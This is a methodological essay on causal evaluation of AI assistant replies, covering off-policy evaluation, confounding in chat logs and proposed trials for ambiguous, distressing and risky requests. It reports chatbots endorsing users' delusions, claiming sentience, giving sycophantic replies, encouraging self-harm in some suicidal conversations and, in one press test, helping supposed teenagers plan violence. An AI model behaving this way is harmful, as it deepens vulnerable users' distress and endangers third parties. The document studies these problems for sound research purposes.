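The same mistake is easy to make with conversations. Suppose 1,000 distressed users write to an assistant, and 200 leave before the fifth turn. A month later, 60% of those 200 are doing badly, compared with 30% of the 800 who stayed. At the fifth turn, the assistant offers half of the 800 a conversation with a human, but the offer has no effect. An analyst who compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't will find 30% doing badly in the first group (120 of 400) and 40% in the second (240 of 600).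 The offer looks helpful only because users had to reach the fifth turn to receive it. The analyst can remove the error by starting follow-up at the fifth turn and comparing only the 800 users who were still there.

Including long-term users of a treatment causes a related problem. One study compared women who were taking hormone therapy with women who weren't, and concluded that the therapy protected against heart disease. A randomized trial later found that it raised the risk. Women whom the therapy harmed early on were less likely to be in the first study. When other researchers reanalyzed the same data, comparing women just starting the therapy with women who weren't, they found an increase in risk similar to the trial's. A study of people who have used a companion chatbot for a year would likewise miss those who quit in the first week because it upset them.

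Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with the real trials they imitated. The correlation between the estimated effects was 0.58, and it rose to 0.83 for the 62 emulations that copied their trial most closely. But 93% of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioral treatments because they are hard to standardize and measure, so its results don't show how well the method works for conversations. Emulation also doesn't remove confounding by variables missing from the data, which is why Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do.

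### AI use and depression

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three waves of a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025. It compared people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less or not at all. The outcome was their later score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

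Of 19,099 people in the first survey, 2,862 were frequent users. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up. Frequent users then scored 0.18 points lower on depression than the others, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). A search for groups of people who responded differently found none.

An earlier survey of 20,847 adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. In comments quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, Perlis and colleagues suggest that confounding may explain such findings, which is plausible because depressed people may turn to AI more. However, the two results don't clearly conflict, because the newer study's interval also includes a modest increase in symptoms.

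The interval makes a large average effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence against rare harm. If frequent users returned for the second survey as often as everyone else, about 470 of them would have done so, and a vulnerable 1% would be about five people. People who became seriously depressed may also have been less likely to answer the second survey.

The study is also of limited use to anyone designing an assistant because its "treatment" was any frequent use of AI, whether for work, school or personal reasons. It counted someone who frequently used AI to write spreadsheet formulas the same as someone who confided in it every night.

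### Reweighting logged conversations

Off-policy evaluation can address narrower questions about replies. A conversation's probability is a product of two kinds of factor, the assistant's chance of giving each reply and the user's chance of writing each message:

$$
P_\pi(\text{conversation}) = P(X_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(A_t \mid H_t)\; P(X_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t).
$$

If the user reacts only to what the assistant writes, the user's factors are the same under the old assistant and the new one. They cancel when we divide one probability by the other, so nobody has to model the user. With $\pi_{\text{log}}$ for the assistant that produced the logs and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the one we want to evaluate, the estimate is

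$$
\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_{it} \mid H_{it})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(A_{it} \mid H_{it})} .
$$

A SMART uses the same kind of weight, but over only two or three random draws. Suppose the logged assistant chose between a question and validation with equal probability at each of ten turns, and the new strategy always specifies one of the two. Each ratio is 2 if the logged reply matches the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. Only 1 conversation in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ matches at every turn, and it gets a weight of 1,024. A company with 100,000 conversations would be left with about 98. If 1% of users are harmed, it would expect about one case among them. Over twenty turns, about 1 conversation in a million would match.

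The method works much better for small changes. If the new strategy differs from the old one at only one turn, the ratios at the other nine turns are all 1, and half of the conversations remain usable.

Comparing exact wording is harder than comparing options. If a new model gives each of the 200 word pieces in a logged reply 5% less probability than the old model did, the ratio for the whole reply is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. Most conversations then get weights near zero, while a few get enormous weights. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that training on multi-turn tasks became severely unstable when the variance of such weights grew large.

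Analysts can cap the weights, but this biases the estimate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by training a simulator on the logs and running the new policy in it. The accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which is also a problem with simulated users.

A third option is to evaluate one turn at a time. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with 280 rated replies from an AI health coach. They estimated how likely the coach had been to use a tool, such as a web search, and to answer briefly or in detail, then reweighted the replies to evaluate other policies. Always using a tool had the highest total score, with weights that depended on users' health literacy (0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one). But never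 using a tool scored slightly higher on both objective results and satisfaction when these were measured separately, so the ranking depends on how the total combines them.

Always using a tool also seemed bad for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. But the pilot sorted only seven users into four types, so this finding may be based on one or two people. The evaluation also treats each turn separately and uses the history produced with the old coach, so the estimates can't show how users would respond after ten turns with a coach that always used a tool. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim that they do.

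### Do the user's traits still confound the logs?

Both methods rely on sequential ignorability, which a trial guarantees by drawing each reply at random. Fresh and Shin argue that this fails in logged conversations because a user's traits $U$ affect both the replies and the outcome:

$$
U \to \text{user's messages} \to H_t \to A_t, \qquad U \to Y .
$$

These arrows do explain why a raw comparison of replies is misleading, but in this chain the traits reach the reply only through the history. If the assistant's reply depends on nothing but a fully recorded history and random sampling noise, then

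$$
P(A_t \mid H_t, U) = P(A_t \mid H_t),
$$

and ignorability holds given that history. A counselor might hear despair in a caller's voice, but a text-based assistant cannot respond to despair that the user has not put into writing. Fresh and Shin accept that the assumption could hold if the observed history captured everything relevant. Their stronger claim, that replies stay confounded even given the history, doesn't follow from the chain.

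Logs often leave out something the model received, such as memories from earlier conversations, a personal instruction the user set months ago, an uploaded image, or a warning from a safety classifier. Users can also influence which reply is logged. If someone regenerates a reply and the log keeps only the last one, the sampling noise is no longer independent of the user, because a person who wants agreement may keep regenerating until they get it.

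Summarizing the history can bring confounding back even when the full record exists. Suppose an analyst labels 1,000 messages "distressed", of which 500 are severe and 500 mild. The assistant, which reads the actual words, gives a crisis number in 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Later, 10% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones come to harm, whether or not the assistant gave the number. Among those who got the number, 42 of 500 are harmed (8.4%), compared with 18 of 500 among the rest (3.6%). The crisis number seems to more than double the risk because the label hides the difference in severity that the assistant responded to.

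Using the full text avoids this error, but then almost no two histories are alike. A developer that has kept the old model and all its inputs can partly solve this problem by running the model 100 times on each recorded history and counting how often it replies with a question. Among users whose histories gave the same chance of a question, say 40%, those who got one can then be compared fairly with those who didn't, even if their conversations had little in common. This doesn't work when the model nearly always chooses the same option, such as giving a crisis number whenever someone mentions suicide.

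### Conversations that became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages using 28 categories and agreed only moderately with human raters. It labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

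The logs show that such replies reached people in serious trouble. We can't tell from them how common these episodes are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who felt harmed, then left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no logs from similar people who came to no harm, so we don't know whether their chatbots replied differently. More than 70% of the chatbot messages in the study counted as sycophantic, but that count included summaries of what the user had said, which good counselors also give.

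Moore and colleagues also found that when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because someone who is becoming attached may both invite romantic replies and stay longer. The analysis adjusted for each message's relative position in the conversation, but a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has more messages after it than one halfway through a 20-message conversation. The result may therefore mean only that romance is more common in long conversations.

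Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to find out who was influencing whom, using 390,447 messages from 19 people recruited in similar ways. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. For the user's messages, the model is

$$
\log \frac{P(\text{delusional})}{1 - P(\text{delusional})} = \alpha + \beta_1 z_{\text{chatbot}} + \beta_2 z_{\text{user}},
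$$

where each $z$ is the faded sum of one side's earlier delusional messages. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

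Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, while the chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence. The model fit the data much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues treat this as evidence of a feedback loop, but acknowledge that predicting one side's messages from the other's doesn't prove cause.

The model also records only whether each message endorses a delusion, which leaves out most of the conversation's history. Suppose a user hints that the chatbot might be alive, the chatbot declares that it is, and the user then agrees. If the hint doesn't count as endorsing a delusion, the chatbot will seem to have introduced the idea. The chatbot's influence on itself is easier to test because no user has to take part. Researchers can edit its earlier delusional messages in a logged conversation and see whether its next reply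 changes.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their later wellbeing, but it had a small indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at follow-up reported lower wellbeing. Through this path, each additional standard deviation of early use was associated with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

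People who used chatbots heavily at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, which could explain their lower wellbeing. But the study measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who had become unhappy or isolated for other reasons may have turned to chatbots afterwards. As in the hormone study, the participants were already established users when the study began. Everyone had used the service for more than a month, and about half for more than a year.

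Most losses occurred because 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. The most intensive users and those with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. To correct for this, the researchers modeled each person's chance of returning and included a term based on it in their analysis of wellbeing. The correction uses the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. It works best if that number has no separate connection with later wellbeing. This is doubtful, because people who do many paid surveys at home may also see fewer friends.

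## Trial plans for ambiguous, escalating and risky conversations

Researchers can use logs and simulated users to help choose which replies to test with real people. The three plans below illustrate what such trials might look like. Nobody has run them, and researchers would have to replace the assumed rates with ones measured in a pilot study.

### Ambiguous requests

A user pastes in a cover letter and writes, "Can you make this shorter?" She may want it cut by half or trimmed enough to fit on a page. The assistant could answer at once, ask one question, or answer and state its assumption, such as "I've cut this to fit on one page." A wrong guess does her little harm, and she may make several such requests a week, so a micro-randomized trial suits this case.

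In this plan, a classifier flags requests with at least two plausible meanings that call for different answers. For each one, the software draws one of the three options with equal probability. It makes no further draws until the user moves on to something else, so only one randomized option can directly affect the outcome. The proximal outcome is a failed exchange, meaning the assistant's first full answer doesn't do what the user meant.

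The user must be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, gives two examples of poor questions. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the assistant little guidance, while most users couldn't answer a question about the internal state of a cache manager.

Counting an exchange as failed whenever the user objects to the answer would be misleading, and a recent experiment shows why. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that asked two questions before answering or to one that answered at once. Each person made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and two of the three broke a stated requirement, for example by missing an installation deadline.

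| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and checked the answer less. They were most likely to keep a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (72%, compared with 59% for other mistakes). Those parts of the answer also followed the user's stated preference, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether being asked or getting a tailored answer made people less careful. The researchers also set the number of mistakes in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking questions helps an assistant make fewer mistakes.

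If a trial relied on complaints, asking would therefore look better than it is. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. In a randomized, blinded comparison, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated a health assistant as more helpful and relevant when it asked for context first. But ratings can rise when the answers contain just as many mistakes. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed tasks complete when the AI agent delivered them, and 27% after checking what it had done.

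In the plan, the software asks the user afterwards which meaning she had in mind, and raters who don't know which option the assistant was assigned compare her reply with the answer she got. Her memory of what she meant may shift toward whatever the assistant produced. A pilot could measure how often this happens by having paid participants write down their meaning beforehand.

Using the same formula as for rare harms, detecting a fall in failed exchanges from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 decision points per option, or 3,750 across the three options. Comparing all three pairs of options and correcting for multiple comparisons takes about 1,660 per option.

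These figures assume that every decision point comes from a different person. Five requests from each of 750 users would supply 3,750 decision points, and so would about 100 from each of 38 heavy users. Because each user gets all three options, stable differences in how often people's requests fail mostly cancel out, but differences in how much people benefit from being asked a question do not. If that benefit varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the trial with 750 users still has about 78% power, while the trial with 38 users drops to about 55%.

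Lin and Qian provide a more exact sample-size calculation for trials with several options and a yes-or-no outcome. They advise adding 10–20% to the sample if the options have unequal probabilities and earlier options may change how variable the outcome is. Learning which users benefit from a question would take an even larger trial. In Drink Less, standard messages worked better than new ones only among people in the lowest of three risk groups, and the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.048$).

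### Escalating distress or false belief

Suppose an adult who has agreed to take part sends two messages in a row, each more distressed than the last, without mentioning suicide or danger. This plan uses a two-stage SMART because the assistant has only a few important choices to make and the main outcome is how the person is doing weeks later.

In both groups, the assistant acknowledges the distress. It then either asks an open question or suggests a small practical step, such as messaging a friend that evening, depending on the first random draw. After three more messages, a classifier given only the user's side of the conversation estimates whether the person has settled.

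All users who are still unsettled see contact details for a support service. A second random draw determines whether the assistant recommends contacting someone that day or first asks what makes it hard to seek help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) judges chatbots against clinical principles that include offering specific sources of help and asking about barriers.

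If a user mentions suicidal intent or another immediate danger, randomization stops and an emergency protocol begins. The researchers still follow that person and include them in the analysis. They do the same for users who leave before the second randomization, who all get the same short check-in the next day. The emergency protocol and the check-in are part of every embedded strategy.

The main outcome is the score on a distress questionnaire eight weeks later. Interviewers phone people who have stopped using the app, without knowing which options those people were assigned. An ordinary two-arm trial would need about 785 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If 60% of users never reach the second draw, a SMART needs about 1,100 people to compare two strategies that start differently. That rises to about 1,400 if a fifth of them can't be contacted at the end. Each second-stage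 option would then have about 220 people with outcomes, enough to detect a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between them.

If a third of the users the classifier flagged weren't distressed and neither reply affected them, the trial would have to be more than twice as large. Even then, it would be far too small to compare suicide attempts.

The same design could test replies to a growing false belief. Suppose a man becomes increasingly convinced that his neighbors are listening through his phone. The assistant could ask what makes him think so or offer an ordinary explanation, but it shouldn't agree with him either way. Its instructions should make clear that it can acknowledge his fear without endorsing the belief, since the warmer models Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more mistakes, especially with sad users. The main outcomes would be how firmly he holds the belief eight weeks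 later, how he sleeps, and whether he still sees other people. If he talked about confronting the neighbors, the trial would switch to the emergency protocol.

### Combining a SMART with an MRT

The distress plan randomizes each person at most twice, but the assistant may write them hundreds of replies over the following eight weeks. A *hybrid design* adds a micro-randomized trial to a SMART to test slow and fast decisions in the same people. For example, *Design of Experiments with Sequential Randomizations on Multiple Timescales* (2023) describes a SMART with four embedded strategies that also randomizes a prompt every day at midday.

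*Evaluating time-varying treatment effects in hybrid SMART-MRT designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) analyzes a completed trial of this kind, M-Bridge, which aimed to reduce heavy drinking among 591 first-year college students. The trial first randomly assigned students to receive personalized online feedback about their drinking either before the fall semester or during its first month. Students then reported their drinking every two weeks. The 158 identified as heavy drinkers were randomly assigned again, to receive either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online health coach.

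The fast part of the trial tested the prompts that asked students to fill in these reports. Each time, the computer randomly chose a prompt that stressed the benefit either to the student or to others. Students were no longer eligible for this randomization once they reported heavy drinking.

A hybrid design can show whether the best fast option depends on the slow one. For two strategies $d$ and $d'$ and a given latest prompt $a$, the effect is

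$$
E\big[\,Y_{t+1}(d, \bar A_{t-1}, a) - Y_{t+1}(d', \bar A_{t-1}, a)\,\big],
$$

where $Y_{t+1}$ is the next report and the earlier prompts $\bar A_{t-1}$ stay random. If the effect is different for the two prompts, the slow and fast decisions interact. In an analysis of 428 of the students, early feedback seemed to reduce drinking at week 2 when the prompt stressed the benefit to others, and to increase it when the prompt stressed the benefit to the student. Both effects had disappeared by week 8.

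The trial provides less evidence about which whole strategy is best. The average maximum number of drinks in a day ranged from 3.4 (95% confidence interval 2.25 to 4.62) for late feedback followed by the email to 4.5 (3.30 to 5.83) for late feedback followed by the coach. The intervals overlap so much that this difference is weak evidence against the coach.

In the distress plan, a similar fast draw could determine whether the assistant opens a later conversation by asking how the person has been. Software could add this draw with almost no extra work. But detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, so 1,400 users would be enough only for an exploratory result.

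### Requests that could hurt someone else

Suppose a man who has been writing angrily about his ex-partner asks the assistant to find out where she lives now. No trial should randomize whether the assistant helps him find her. It could randomize how the assistant declines:

- It refuses and explains that finding her could put her at risk.
- It declines, then redirects the conversation to what has happened between them and mentions a service for people worried about their own behavior.
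- It gives partial help by explaining in general terms how a lawyer or mediator can pass on a message, and says openly that it won't help find her.

The software randomly picks an option at the first such request and uses it for the whole conversation, which avoids combinations of options that nobody has approved. The trial excludes minors and anyone who threatens violence or describes a plan, and their conversations go to trained staff under a safety protocol.

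The main experiment on refusal styles is Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), in which 480 people rated replies to questions while imagining they had either a harmless or a harmful motive. Bare refusals got the worst ratings. Partial answers, which gave general information but no usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half.

However, these partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing. That isn't honest, and real users might find it evasive, so in this plan the assistant says when it is leaving something out, though users may like this less. People also preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, so the trial can't use satisfaction to decide between the options.

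Reactions to a refusal also depend on how many came before it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each, of which none, two or four were refusals. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two. When there were four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The AI in this experiment refused because it lacked reliable information, and people may react differently to refusals of dangerous requests. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that repeating a refusal word for word led users to escalate or stop interacting. A trial should therefore specify what the assistant does if the user asks again, and record the number of earlier refusals.

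People may also come to see a refusal differently over time. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals to rate refusals in mental health conversations from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, but they are a reason to measure more than immediate frustration.

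The plan's proximal outcome is whether the man, in his next message, takes up what the assistant offered. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 conversations per option. The distal outcome is whether he makes further requests over the next month that could help him track, harass or hurt someone. He might also make fewer such requests because he had turned to another source, so the researchers would have to report separately how many people stopped using the assistant.

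In the field experiment *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to recruit 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments. After people agreed to take part, the researchers assigned them to one of several chatbots that encouraged better behavior or to a control group that didn't chat. Many participants reflected on what they had written, and some expressed remorse. But over the following month, none of the chatbots significantly reduced toxic behavior compared with the control group.

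When requests are too dangerous to test with real users, researchers can simulate users or pose as users themselves. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested 10 popular chatbots and found that eight would help plan violence. Such tests can reveal dangerous replies, but they don't show what would stop a real attacker.

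### The three plans compared

| | Ambiguous requests | Escalating distress | Requests that could hurt others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Each request with several plausible meanings | After two increasingly distressed messages, and again three messages later if the user is unsettled | First risky request in a conversation |
| Options | Answer, ask one question, or answer with a stated assumption | First an open question or a practical step; then advice to contact somebody or a question about barriers | Explained refusal, redirection, or open partial help |
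| Design | MRT | Two-stage SMART | MRT with one draw per conversation |
| Proximal outcome | Whether the first full answer fits what the user meant | Whether the user has settled | Whether the user takes up what the assistant offers |
| Distal outcome | Mistakes the user catches in a test task a month later | Distress after eight weeks | Further risky requests within a month |
| Exclusions | Requests where a wrong guess could cause serious harm | Minors and anyone in immediate danger | Minors and anyone who threatens or plans violence |
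| Sample size | 1,250 decision points per option | 1,400 users | 385 conversations per option |
| Question left unanswered | Does an assistant that always asks make people less careful? | What works best in a crisis? | Does any option prevent violence? |

### From simulation to trial

All three plans should start with simulated users, mainly to check that the assistant does what it was randomly assigned to do. For ambiguous requests, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) offers a useful model, in which the simulated user knows what it meant, judges whether the answer fits, and can correct the assistant in one sentence without giving away the answer. For distress, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* has the user decline help up to ten times and then change the subject, and measures how long the chatbot keeps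 recommending help. For refusals, coders could use the scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which records whether a reply complies and, if it doesn't, how it declines.

A pilot would be justified if the assistant carried out the assigned option in at least 95% of replies, raters could tell the options apart, and several thousand simulated conversations produced no unacceptable reply. The second condition is easy to overlook, but when Foote and colleagues tested their chatbots by playing difficult users themselves, the most common problem was that the chatbots behaved too much alike. The simulation need not show a benefit, since simulated users may react differently from real ones.

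The pilot then measures what the simulation can't, such as how often real conversations become eligible and how many people answer the final survey. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* plans this step for a chatbot app for people with chronic pain. A four-week trial of the app with and without its timed interventions will show how often people meet the criteria for each intervention and how often they use it. These results and interviews will determine the design and starting probabilities of a 12-week MRT.

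A pilot can also show whether an outcome is worth measuring. Zheng and colleagues first showed 21 people answers that broke a stated requirement and answers that got a fact wrong. Six people noticed the broken requirement, but only one noticed the factual error. The main study used only broken requirements, because people might have caught too few factual errors to compare. This was sensible, but it means we don't know how clarifying questions affect people's ability to catch factual errors.

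The pilot's estimate of the effect shouldn't determine whether the full trial goes ahead. With 50 decision points per option, the standard error for the difference in the rate of failed exchanges is about 9 percentage points, so the pilot can't distinguish a fall of 5 points from no change or from harm. The full trial would be justified if enough conversations were eligible, at least 80% of participants answered the final survey, and clinicians who read the transcripts found no reply they would now rule out.

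Better conversations in a pilot don't justify a release either. Foote and colleagues redesigned their chatbots after a first wave of participants found them condescending. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. Part of the improvement may be due to a gentler invitation, which fewer people accepted (9%, down from 20%). But toxic behavior over the next month didn't change significantly in either wave.

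For ambiguous requests, a developer could reasonably release the best option once the full trial showed that it reduced failed exchanges without making users worse at catching mistakes. For distress, a good result at eight weeks would justify a confirmatory trial of the best strategy against the current assistant. For requests that could hurt others, a developer could adopt the option that more people accept if it did not increase risky requests over the next month, though the developer would still have no evidence that the option prevents violence.
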